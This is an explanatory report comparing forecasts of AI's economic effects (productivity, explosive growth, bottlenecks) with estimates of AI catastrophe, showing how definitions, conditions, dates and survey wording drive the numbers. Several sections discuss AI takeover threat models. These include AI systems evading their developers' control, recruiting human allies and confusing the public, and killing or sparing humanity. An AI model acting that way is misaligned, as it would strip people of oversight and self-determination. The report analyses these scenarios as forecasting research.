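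Other methods do not need the four inputs. Aghion and Bunel also compare AI with past technologies. AI would add 1.3 points a year to productivity growth if it matched the effect of electricity in Europe in the 1920s, and 0.8 if it matched that of computers and the internet in the United States around 2000. The economist Jonathan Haskel uses investment in software, data and other intangible assets, and estimates up to 1 point a year for the United States and 0.3 for Europe, according to MS2Discovery's *Distinguished visiting speaker AI as an innovation*. Apart from the 0.3 for Europe, these figures are closer to 0.68 than to 0.07, but they all measure labour productivity, which usually rises faster than TFP. The historical comparison also assumes that AI is about as important as electricity or the internet, which is much of what the forecasters disagree about.

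### Three scenarios from one model

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a newer working paper from Anthropic's research institute, uses almost the same formula to describe very different futures. It compares three scenarios for the US economy at the start of 2030, without assigning them probabilities.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
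| Tasks that AI affects, weighted by wages | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work actually done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost reduction, as a logarithm | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| The same reduction in per cent | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Labour share | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| TFP compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |

The TFP gain is 19 times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, although no single input is more than three times as large. The three inputs that vary contribute about equally, unlike in the previous comparison.

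The inputs to Korinek and colleagues' model are defined differently from the similar-looking inputs to the 2024 forecasts. Acemoglu's 23% and Aghion and Bunel's 50% are shares of exposed tasks for which AI would be profitable, whereas Korinek and colleagues use the share of work that people actually do with AI. A hospital might profit from using AI to write discharge letters and still take five years to introduce it, so using the 50% in the newer model would mean assuming that every firm adopts AI as soon as it is profitable.

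Exposure is also measured in a different unit. Korinek and colleagues weight tasks by their share of wages, so their 20% matches 20% of GDP only if labour makes up the same share of costs in exposed tasks as elsewhere. They express cost reductions as logarithms, which are well above the ordinary percentages when the reductions are large. A log reduction of 0.80 is a saving of about 55%, so reading it as 80% overstates the saving by 25 percentage points.

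The forecasts also cover different periods. The MIT Stone Center treats the newer results as gains over six years and converts them into yearly rates of 0.12, 0.51 and 2.10 percentage points, compared with 0.07 for Acemoglu's forecast. On this basis, the modest scenario's yearly gain is almost twice Acemoglu's, even though the total gains of 0.7% and 0.66% are nearly identical.

Hulten's theorem remains a reasonable approximation even for the large changes in the extreme scenario, where multiplying the four inputs gives 14.4% and the full model gives 13.4%. This one-point error is small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs.

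The plausibility of the inputs is harder to judge. All three scenarios start from mid-2026, when Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI affected 14% of tasks and that people used it for 10% of that work. AI therefore did about 1.4% of all work. That share grows to 4%, 12% or 30% by 2030, depending on the scenario, so the extreme scenario requires a roughly twentyfold increase in three and a half years.

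The starting point may be too low. A task counts towards the 14% only if records show enough work-related use of Claude, and the 10% is lower because it adjusts again for limited use. The 2030 values are separate assumptions, based on what Eloundou and colleagues say AI could do. A higher starting point would therefore mean that slower growth is enough to reach the same 2030 levels.

### What the formula leaves out

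The formula measures how much cheaper existing tasks become. If AI helps a laboratory discover a treatment for a disease that nobody could treat before, there was no earlier task to make cheaper, so the formula leaves out most of the benefit.

The formula also estimates only TFP, which excludes the effect of additional machines. When AI takes over tasks from people, firms want more computers and data centres. In the extreme scenario, the stock of machines, buildings and other capital ends up 56% larger than it would have been without AI. This is the main reason GDP rises by 32.4% while TFP rises by 13.4%. The substantial scenario's 8.3% for GDP is almost 13 times Acemoglu's 0.66% for TFP, but the scenario's TFP figure is less than five times his.

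The size of this effect depends on how readily investors provide capital when returns rise, which Korinek and colleagues have to assume. In their main calculation, the capital stock grows by 3% for every 1% increase in the price of renting it. If it grows by only 1%, the GDP gain in the extreme scenario falls to 21.3%. If investors supply unlimited capital at the old price, the gain is 43.3%. Changing this one uncertain assumption roughly doubles the GDP gain without any change in what AI can do. They based the 3% figure on research by Ben Moll and others. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) names Moll among the economists who doubt that growth will be as high as in some of these scenarios.

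Automated research may be the largest omission. Cheaper production raises the level of output once, and growth then returns to its old rate, whereas faster research could raise the growth rate itself. Aghion and Bunel regard their estimate as a lower bound for this reason, but they add that weak competition among AI suppliers could make the gains smaller. They also point out that research has slow steps. An AI system can propose millions of new materials, but somebody still has to make and test them.

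Korinek and colleagues include research in their model, but it has very little effect by 2030. They assume the economy spends a fixed share of GDP on research, so in the extreme scenario, where GDP is 32% higher, the research budget is also 32% higher. Based on past research productivity, this would eventually raise the stock of ideas by about 10%. Most of that gain takes decades, and by 2030 the stock is only 0.6% larger than without AI.

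This result follows largely from how Korinek and colleagues built their model, in which better ideas make workers more productive but do not lead to better AI. They instead include any gains from AI that improves itself in the cost reductions they assume for each scenario. They describe their estimate of the research effect as probably a lower bound.

### How growth could become explosive

Explosive growth usually means growth about ten times as fast as in today's richest economies, or roughly 20% a year. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) uses this definition and reviews arguments for and against explosive growth. Models that produce growth this fast include the two feedback loops that the 2024 formula leaves out.

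In one loop, companies reinvest output in capital, which produces more output. Today, machines need workers, so each machine a company adds without hiring increases output by less than the one before. If AI can do all the work, a shortage of workers no longer limits what new machines add. Suppose $100 of machines produces $30 of output a year, and the owners spend half of it on more machines. Ignoring wear, the stock of machines and its output then both grow by 15% a year. If better designs raise the output of $100 of machines to $60, growth doubles to 30%.

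In the other loop, better AI does more research, which leads to better AI. For this loop to speed up, each doubling of research effort must yield more than one doubling of progress (*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, 2026). Korinek and colleagues use a return of 0.35 for the economy as a whole, so doubling research effort raises the stock of ideas by 27% in the long run. If that made AI researchers 27% more productive, the next round would add about 9% and the one after that 3%, and the loop would fade out. With a return of 1.2, the gains would be 130%, then about 170%, and would keep growing.

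An explosion driven by research alone therefore requires much higher returns in AI research than in research generally. Full automation of the economy makes the condition easier to meet, because growing output can then pay for more machines to do research.

The 18% annual growth from Korinek and Suh assumes full automation within 20 years. Cunningham (2025) adds in *Forecasts of AI growth extended* that wages fall by about 85% in that scenario, and that output doubles every four years if full automation takes only five years. Doubling every four years is about 19% a year, almost the same rate as in the 20-year scenario. In this model, faster automation mainly makes the growth explosion start sooner and has little effect on how fast the economy then grows.

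### The bottleneck reply

Many economists doubt that these loops can run freely, because most products require many tasks and the slowest ones hold back the rest. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call these slow tasks weak links. They estimate that, task by task, machine productivity has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than worker productivity. Jones and Tonetti describe their numbers as preliminary, and an earlier abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) reproduces, gave at least 5 points for a similar measure. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of their talk, attributes around half of past economic growth to automation. Machines have thus improved rapidly for decades while the economy has grown at an ordinary rate.

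The strength of this argument depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily the economy can use more of one task in place of another. At an elasticity of zero, tasks are like bicycle wheels and frames, and extra wheels are useless without more frames. At higher values, a plentiful task can partly make up for a scarce one.

Suppose AI makes a share *x* of all work, measured by cost, free and unlimited, and all workers and machines move to the remaining tasks. If the elasticity *σ* is below 1, output then grows by a factor of (1 − *x*)^(−1/(1 − *σ*)).

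| Share of work that becomes free | Elasticity near 0 | Elasticity of 0.5 | Elasticity of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times today's output | 4 times | No limit |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | No limit |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | No limit |

Korinek and colleagues use an elasticity of 0.5 and note that published estimates range from below 1 to above 1, while Jones and Tonetti assume a value below 0.5. The choice matters as much as any input to the 2024 formula. If half of all work becomes free over 20 years, growth rises by about 3.5 percentage points a year at an elasticity near 0 and about 7 points at 0.5. If 90% becomes free, growth rises by about 12 points a year at an elasticity near 0 and about 26 points at 0.5.

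Bottlenecks limit growth only as long as much of the work remains hard to automate. At an elasticity of 0.5, automating 90% of work within 20 years would cause explosive growth even if AI could never do the remaining 10%. This example leaves out the cost of running AI, so actual gains would be smaller. Jones (2026) likewise argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth speeds up only once AI has taken over the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains.

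Much of the remaining dispute is about timing. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticises Jones and Tonetti's paper for projections in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. But according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the paper also contains a much faster scenario, in which growth rises to 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, mainly because automation would happen earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume. People who accept that weak links exist can therefore publish forecasts as different as 4% in total and 13% a year.

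Research also has weak links. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) discusses human judgment in parts of research that AI cannot do, and computing power for experiments and for training new models. If the number of AI researchers grows but they must share the same computers for experiments, each additional one contributes less. However, *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a recent model in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

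The 2023 review of explosive growth faults critics for rarely calculating how much growth the bottlenecks they cite would still allow. Jones and Tonetti's model partly addresses this, although its results depend on the assumed elasticity and speed of automation. The review puts the odds of "widespread automation and subsequent explosive growth" by 2100 at about even, and warns that any such estimate extends economic models far beyond the conditions in which they have been tested.

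Karger and colleagues report these odds as the chance of explosive growth if AI that can broadly replace human labour arrives. The review's wording instead describes the chance that such AI arrives and explosive growth follows. For someone who thinks such AI has a 70% chance of arriving by 2100, a 50% chance of explosive growth if it arrives means a 35% chance of both.

The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey expect far less growth than these models produce. Even if AI progresses rapidly, they forecast GDP growth of only 3.5% a year, about a fifth of Korinek and Suh's 18%. But in the survey's rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks, while Korinek and Suh get 18% by assuming that AI can do all of them. If the bottleneck argument is right, the few remaining tasks could account for much of the difference.

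## Do estimates of AI catastrophe describe the same event?

Estimates of AI catastrophe do not all describe the same event, whereas growth forecasts differ by large factors but all describe output. A P(doom) can be the probability of extinction, of permanent disempowerment or, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out, of the collapse of civilisation. Under California law, an incident that injures 51 people can count as catastrophic even if nobody dies.

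### From 50 casualties to eight billion deaths

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to explain how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

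New York's legislature chose a similar threshold when it passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought the act's wording close to California's.

Forecasters usually mean something far larger. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. In a population of eight billion, that is 800 million deaths, or 16 million times California's threshold and 8 million times New York's original one. These ratios are far larger than those between any two forecasts of jobs or growth. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance of AI causing such a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01%. An insurer could agree with them and still think a catastrophe by California's definition more likely than not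 by then.

Definitions that share a 10% threshold can still cover different events. *The AI Risk Spectrum* also calls a risk catastrophic at about 10% of the world's population, but it counts people affected rather than people killed, so mass unemployment across several large countries could qualify.

Philosophers define the worst outcomes by what humanity loses rather than by how many people die. Toby Ord calls an existential catastrophe "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential" (quoted in Hadshar). Nick Bostrom's older definition covers the extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth and any permanent, drastic loss of its potential. For a 2023 study, the Forecasting Research Institute defined an existential catastrophe numerically, as either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, world output stays below $1 trillion a year (about a hundredth of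 today's output) or the population stays below one million.

An AI takeover is different again. In a lecture quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once led alignment work at OpenAI, defined it as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

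| Source | Term | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | Critical harm | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage |
| *The AI Risk Spectrum* | Catastrophic risk | About 10% of people affected, with recovery possible |
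| 2022 tournament | Catastrophe | Over 10% of people die within five years |
| 2022 tournament | Extinction | Fewer than 5,000 people are left |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2023 | Existential catastrophe | Extinction, or a collapse that lasts a million years |
| Christiano, 2026 | AI takeover | AI systems decide what happens and nobody can stop them |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe | Humanity's long-term potential is destroyed |
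| Bostrom | Existential catastrophe | Extinction, or permanent and drastic loss of potential |

These events do not form a single scale from mild to severe. A takeover might kill nobody, while a virus that a terrorist designs with an AI's help might kill almost everyone without any AI taking over. The stricter definitions can also conflict. If an epidemic left 4,000 survivors and their numbers grew by 1% a year, the world would have a million people again after about 550 years. The epidemic would count as an extinction under the tournament's rule, but not as an existential catastrophe under the institute's definition if the economy also recovered.

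### What the tournament's participants answered

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. They first made their own forecasts, then worked in teams, where they wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so they used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and those who came closest scored highest. The extinction question asked how likely AI was to "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000" by each of three dates. Hadshar gives the medians.

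| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Superforecasters thought an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 5.6 times as likely as extinction, and AI experts thought it was four times as likely. Changing the event therefore shifts a group's estimate by almost as much as the eightfold difference between the groups on extinction. Comparing one group's estimate for extinction with the other's for catastrophe can make the experts' estimate look only 1.4 times as high as the superforecasters' (3% for extinction against 2.13% for catastrophe) or 32 times as high (12% for catastrophe against 0.38% for extinction).

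The arguments also depend on which event is being forecast. Several teams thought extinction unlikely because some people would always survive somewhere. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and that uncontacted peoples number about 10,000, twice the tournament's limit for extinction. To cause extinction, an AI system would have to hunt down people who pose no threat to it. This is a good reason to give extinction a low probability, but it has little bearing on the death of 800 million people and none on a takeover.

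No fixed ratio converts one kind of estimate into another. Forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance that AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 at 3.99%, and the chance that it kills over 95% at 1.9%, about half as much. In a survey by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, the estimate was 5% both for a superintelligent AI killing a billion people and for one causing extinction. Across estimates, mass death ranged from equally likely to 5.6 times as likely as extinction, depending on who answered and what they had to estimate.

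Hadshar lists these figures beside the tournament's and explains in footnotes that the definitions differ. The death of 95% of humanity would leave 400 million people alive, which is 80,000 times the tournament's limit for extinction. The row for the death of over 10% of people includes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate of about 14% by 2070. But Carlsmith was estimating the chance that AI systems seek power in harmful ways, causing roughly $1 trillion in damage. The COVID-19 pandemic cost far more than that and killed well under 1% of the world's population.

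The medians also reflect who took part. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement with a strong interest in existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, according to a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower risks. Among the top fifth by this measure, the median for extinction by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts, of whom there were only five. It isn't clear that people who are good at predicting others' answers are also good at predicting what AI will do. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well on 38 shorter-term questions resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting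 Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

### Paul Christiano's five probabilities

In 2023 a headline in TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* gave Christiano's estimate as 50%. On the podcast the headline was based on, he had said that the chance of doom might reach 50/50 shortly after AI becomes as capable as people. He had also put the chance of an AI takeover at 10–20%. After seeing people misinterpret such numbers, he published a list with a separate probability for each event.

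| Event | Christiano's probability, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Most people die because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| AI systems built by humans take over | 15% |
| Most people die, for any reason, within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| AI systems take over, including later ones built by AI | 22% |
| Humanity irreversibly ruins its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

By "powerful AI" he meant AI that makes human labour obsolete. The 46% is the sum of 22% for takeover, 9% for mass death without a takeover (such as from a more destructive war), and 15% for other failures (such as a permanent dystopia). It is 4.2 times his 11% for death by takeover, even though he gave both estimates on the same day.

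Christiano warned that his figures were rough and that he might say 33% one day and 66% another. His answer could therefore vary by a factor of two from day to day, while the choice of event could change it by a factor of four. Journalists who ask for a single P(doom) leave the choice of event to the person answering or to the headline writer.

The list also shows that Christiano expected a takeover to kill most people in about half of cases (11 of 22 percentage points). He thought people had a fair chance of surviving because AI systems might care about humans a little, even if they cared much more about other things.

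### Is it doom if people survive?

Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research thinks humanity is so likely to survive an AI takeover that questions about extinction miss most of the danger. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, he wrote that extinction is perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes from AI. In another comment, he estimated that the institute's definition of existential catastrophe covers about a quarter of the catastrophe he expects from AI takeover.

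Given these fractions, someone who shares Greenblatt's view and puts the chance of such a catastrophe at 20% would answer about 4% to a question about extinction and 5% to one that uses the institute's definition. Including a million-year collapse adds only one percentage point because Greenblatt expects the economy to grow enormously under AI control, and whoever is in power to keep some humans around. In one of his scenarios, AI systems kill billions of people and leave the survivors perhaps a billionth of all resources, still enough to live on comfortably. The institute's definition would not cover this scenario, because world output never falls below $1 trillion or the population below a million.

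The institute had wanted a definition closer to Ord's. In a reply collected in *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies*, Josh Rosenberg, who co-wrote the study, explained that they could not find satisfactory criteria for an "unrecoverable dystopia" or for the loss of humanity's potential. Advisers who worried about AI had also thought that extinction and collapse would cover enough. As a check, the institute asked about the death of over 60% of people within five years. With this definition, the worried participants' median rose from 20% to 32% and the sceptics' from 0.12% to 1%, which was a larger increase in relative terms.

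The institute also tried to ask about power directly, by having participants give the year in which they would agree that AI had "displaced humans as the primary force that determines what happens in the future". Greenblatt objected that this could include a world where people follow the advice of AI systems that serve their interests. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he limits takeover to cases where AI systems seriously violate their developer's intentions and no other group of humans controls them. Christiano's 2026 definition does not specify whether the AI's goals have to be bad for people, but he almost certainly means a bad outcome, given his account of what would follow.

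Deaths can at least be counted, but people might not agree that a takeover was happening. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's warning that AI systems could recruit human allies and confuse the public. An ordinary person might then be unable to tell whether AI was the problem or a government was abusing it. If so, forecasters would struggle to agree on whether a predicted takeover had happened.

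Much of the dispute is about what humanity would lose. Suppose everyone lives long and well in the solar system, but AI systems take the rest of the reachable universe, about four billion galaxies. Under Bostrom's definition this is probably an existential catastrophe, because humanity has permanently lost nearly all of its potential. Someone who doesn't count this outcome as doom could therefore put the probability of doom at 20% and of existential catastrophe at over 90% without contradiction.

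Critics of this usage measure loss against what people have now. They argue that because nobody owns or relies on those galaxies, losing them is nothing like the violent death of everyone alive. They add that people call a war "existential" when it threatens to destroy a country, not when it merely limits the country's later growth. Defenders of Bostrom's usage reply that humanity could reach those galaxies if it kept control, and that handing them over by accident is a loss even if the people left behind are content. Some also point out that Bostrom refers to intelligent life from Earth, which could include AI. If the AI systems filled the galaxies with things worth having, less potential would be lost, or perhaps none.

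How much the choice matters depends on how likely people are to survive a takeover. Those who expect few survivors point to what powerful groups of humans have done to weaker ones and to other species. They think an AI that took everything would be unlikely to spare humanity. Greenblatt and Christiano think it plausible that it would, because sparing people would use almost none of its resources. If the first group is right, nearly every takeover ends in extinction, so estimates of takeover and extinction should be similar. If Greenblatt is right, the two differ about fivefold, and readers can infer little from an estimate of extinction about the chance that humans lose control. Christiano, quoted by Wells, considers that loss terrible even without deaths because it would be close to "the end of human sovereignty and self-determination".

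### Which causes count

A question about human extinction from any cause will get a higher answer than one about extinction from AI. When the tournament asked both, superforecasters gave a median of 1% for extinction by 2100 from any cause, 2.6 times their figure for AI. For catastrophe from any cause they gave 9%, about four times their figure for AI. Their medians for extinction from AI, nuclear war, pathogens and natural disasters add up to about 0.47%, less than half of their 1% for extinction from any cause. Causes that nobody listed may account for some of the gap, but medians from separate questions need not add up anyway.

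Forecasters can also disagree about whether AI is to blame for a catastrophe. If AI speeds up weapons development and a war with those weapons kills most people, one forecaster may attribute the deaths to AI and another may not. Christiano did not, which is why his 20% estimate for mass death after powerful AI is almost twice his 11% estimate for death by takeover. The same problem arises if a dictator uses obedient AI systems to rule forever. Greenblatt would not call this a takeover, because no AI has gone against its developer's intentions, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* counts a permanent totalitarian regime as an existential risk.

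### What the forecaster assumes

Many people assume that human-level AI arrives when they give their P(doom), often without saying so. The online essay *Stop talking about p(doom)* lists "doom" given AGI and "doom" given superintelligence among the quantities that people call P(doom). If a catastrophe requires AGI, its overall probability is the estimate given AGI multiplied by the chance that AGI arrives in time, as with explosive growth.

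Suppose two people both think AGI would bring a 20% risk of catastrophe. If one gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving this century and the other gives it 10%, their overall estimates of the risk from AGI this century are 18% and 2%. This ninefold difference comes entirely from their disagreement about when AGI will arrive.

Carlsmith's 14% shows the same effect in a longer chain. He gave a 65% chance that advanced AI capable of planning and strategy becomes possible and affordable by 2070. If it does, he gave an 80% chance of strong incentives to use it, then a 40% chance that safe versions are much harder to build than superficially attractive unsafe ones, and then a 65% chance of harm on the trillion-dollar scale. The product is 13.5%. If we assume such AI will be possible, the first factor drops out and the result rises to 21%. Carlsmith's estimate for existential catastrophe is lower, at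 5%, because the harm also has to become permanent.

After the tournament, its organisers asked participants to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. Hadshar concludes that superforecasters more than quadruple their estimates if AGI arrives, but the original question was about extinction caused by AI, while the follow-up asked only for the probability of "human extinction". The superforecasters had already given 1% for extinction from any cause, without assuming AGI. Some of the increase may therefore come from including other causes of extinction, and nobody can tell how much from these answers.

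The assumed event matters too. One version of the follow-up asked participants to assume AGI, which it defined as either cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or an equally profound transformation. Another asked them to assume that world output in some year by 2070 would be more than 15% above its previous peak. The superforecasters' median was 1% under both assumptions, but the experts' was 6% with AGI and 3% with fast growth.

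Forecasts also depend on what forecasters assume people will do about the danger. Christiano's 15% estimate for a takeover by AI that humans build accounted for realistic efforts to prevent one. In the discussion of his list, he said the figure would be more like 50% with no such efforts. He added that it is unclear what "no effort" would mean, since companies have commercial reasons to build AI that does what customers want. When one expert says 15% and another says 50%, the second may be estimating the risk if nobody tries to prevent a takeover, rather than the risk they actually expect.

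### By what date?

The essay on P(doom) lists different periods for P(doom) estimates, such as the next 5 to 10 years and the next 80 to 200. It says the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means the chance that AI ever kills everyone. A longer period can only raise the probability of a given event, by an amount that depends on when the forecaster expects the danger.

The obvious way to convert between periods is to assume the same risk every year. Superforecasters gave 0.38% for extinction by 2100, which was 78 years away:

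yearly risk = 1 − (1 − 0.0038)^(1/78) ≈ 0.0049%

The conversion gives about 0.04% over the eight years to 2030, about 390 times the superforecasters' actual answer of 0.0001%, or one in a million. By 2050 it gives 0.14%, more than four times their answer of 0.03%.

For the AI experts, the same method gives 0.31% by 2030, about 16 times their answer of 0.02%. But by 2050 it gives 1.09%, close to their answer of 1.1%. Dividing the risk in each period by the period's length shows why the method works so much better for the experts.

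| Period | Superforecasters, average risk of extinction per year | AI experts, average risk of extinction per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2030 | 0.00001% | 0.0025% |
| 2030 to 2050 | 0.0015% | 0.054% |
| 2050 to 2100 | 0.007% | 0.038% |

Both groups saw very little risk before 2030 compared with later years. The experts' estimate of yearly risk peaks between 2030 and 2050 and then falls slightly, while the superforecasters' estimate keeps rising. The medians for each date may come from different people, so the table only roughly reflects any one person's view. But it fits the teams' written arguments, many of which were about whether sufficiently advanced AI would exist soon enough.

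The date therefore also affects how far apart the two groups seem. The experts' median estimate for extinction by 2030 is 200 times the superforecasters'. The ratio falls to 37 for 2050 and eight for 2100, but the difference grows from 0.02 percentage points for 2030 to 2.6 for 2100.

Small differences between distant dates matter much less. Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at 10% over a century ending in 2120. At a constant yearly risk, ending the period in 2100 would lower this to about 8%, which is still more than 20 times the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction by 2100. Most of that gap must come from Ord's broader definition or from different beliefs about AI.

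Some estimates have no fixed end date. Christiano's 46% chance of a ruined future covers the ten years after powerful AI arrives, whenever that is. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of such AI by 2090, and agrees with Christiano about what would follow, should put the chance of a ruined future from this source by 2100 at about 23%.

### Forecasts from late 2026

Recent warnings cover much shorter periods. Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by saying he sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He described the risk as something like a coin flip if AI development continues as fast as possible, and hoped governments would slow it down. A week later, according to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. He also gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody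 slows down. Christiano had recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, but *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he was speaking as a private citizen.

The 50% and 10% estimates are consistent. A 50% chance over three years averages about 21% a year, and Christiano said the risk over the next year would be significantly more than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions. The 10% figure allows for the possibility that they slow down. If a takeover within a year requires superintelligence, then a risk of over 10% and a one in three chance of superintelligence imply that he thinks superintelligence would take over in more than 30% of cases, at least without precautions.

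The coin flip is a closer match for Christiano's earlier 50% for a takeover if nobody tries to prevent one than for his 22% from 2023. Comparing it with the 22% would make his estimate appear to have more than doubled. The conditions for the coin flip and the 50% are not identical, since companies can move fast and still do some safety work. But on this comparison, the main change between 2023 and 2026 is that Christiano now gives about even odds of a takeover in the next three years, rather than at some unspecified time.

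Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). This is lower than Christiano's 50% chance of takeover, but extinction is a much worse event. If takeovers killed most people half of the time, as Christiano's 2023 figures implied, a 50% chance of takeover would mean a 25% chance of most people dying and a lower chance of extinction, so the two might hardly disagree.

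Hubinger's estimate is much harder to reconcile with that of the 2022 superforecasters. Both concern extinction, and the superforecasters' estimate runs to 2050, some 14 years past the end of Hubinger's decade. Yet their median was only 0.03%, less than a three-hundredth of Hubinger's figure. A stricter reading of "extinction" could explain a little of the gap. The superforecasters also stopped updating their answers on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, so some would probably give a higher figure today.

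## How much disagreement is left when everyone answers the same question?

Hubinger's estimate of over 10% for extinction within a decade is more than 300 times the superforecasters' median of 0.03% for extinction from AI by 2050, but Hubinger and the superforecasters did not answer the same question in the same form. Some researchers have made fairer comparisons, either by changing only how they asked about the same event or by putting one detailed question to people they knew would disagree.

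### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

The organisers of the 2022 tournament also surveyed 912 college graduates. When the graduates answered in percentages, their median estimate was 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

In a follow-up survey of the same sample, the organisers gave respondents ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". This time the medians were 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

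The estimate for all causes fell by a factor of 750,000, and the estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000. Both drops are close to six orders of magnitude, which is larger than the gap of about four orders between LeCun's and Yampolskiy's published estimates.

The change also reversed which group gave the higher estimate. In the percentage form, the public put the chance of extinction from AI at 2%, about five times the superforecasters' 0.38%. In the 1-in-X form, the public's estimate was less than a hundred-thousandth of the superforecasters'. Depending on the form used, a newspaper could have reported that ordinary people worry more about AI than skilled forecasters do, or that they hardly worry at all.

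The follow-up both changed the answer format and added the examples, so nobody can tell which lowered the estimates. The format could have lowered them. Most percentages in daily life lie between 1 and 99, so a person who thinks extinction is very unlikely but possible may write 1% or 5%. People mostly see odds used for rare events such as lottery wins, so when asked for odds, the same person may write 1 in a million. The examples could also have lowered the estimates, because 1 in 20 looks very high for the end of humanity after reading the lightning example.

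Researchers would need more groups to separate the two effects. One group would answer in percentages after seeing the rare events written as percentages, with lightning at about 0.0003%. Another would answer in the 1-in-X form after seeing only common events, such as rolling a five with a die (1 in 6).

The lower figure is not necessarily closer to what people believe. It implies that humanity's extinction by 2100 is 50 times less likely than one person's death by lightning, and the respondents may have picked a large number because the examples contained large numbers. Most of them probably had no estimate in mind before the survey, and each format led them to a different one.

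The organisers did not repeat the experiment with experts or superforecasters. The effect may be smaller for them, because many of the experts already had a view on the question and superforecasters have practice with probabilities. The superforecasters were also willing to write percentages far below 1, as their median for extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.0001%. But an effect much smaller than a factor of 600,000 could still matter. If the 1-in-X form lowered the AI experts' 3% by a factor of only 100, their estimate would be 0.03%, well below the superforecasters' 0.38%.

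### Four wordings in one survey of researchers

The 2023 survey of AI researchers shows how much wording matters when the answer format stays nearly the same. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent one of three questions about extinction. Nearly all respondents also divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of AI that can do every task, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

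| Event | Answers | Median | Mean | Share who gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
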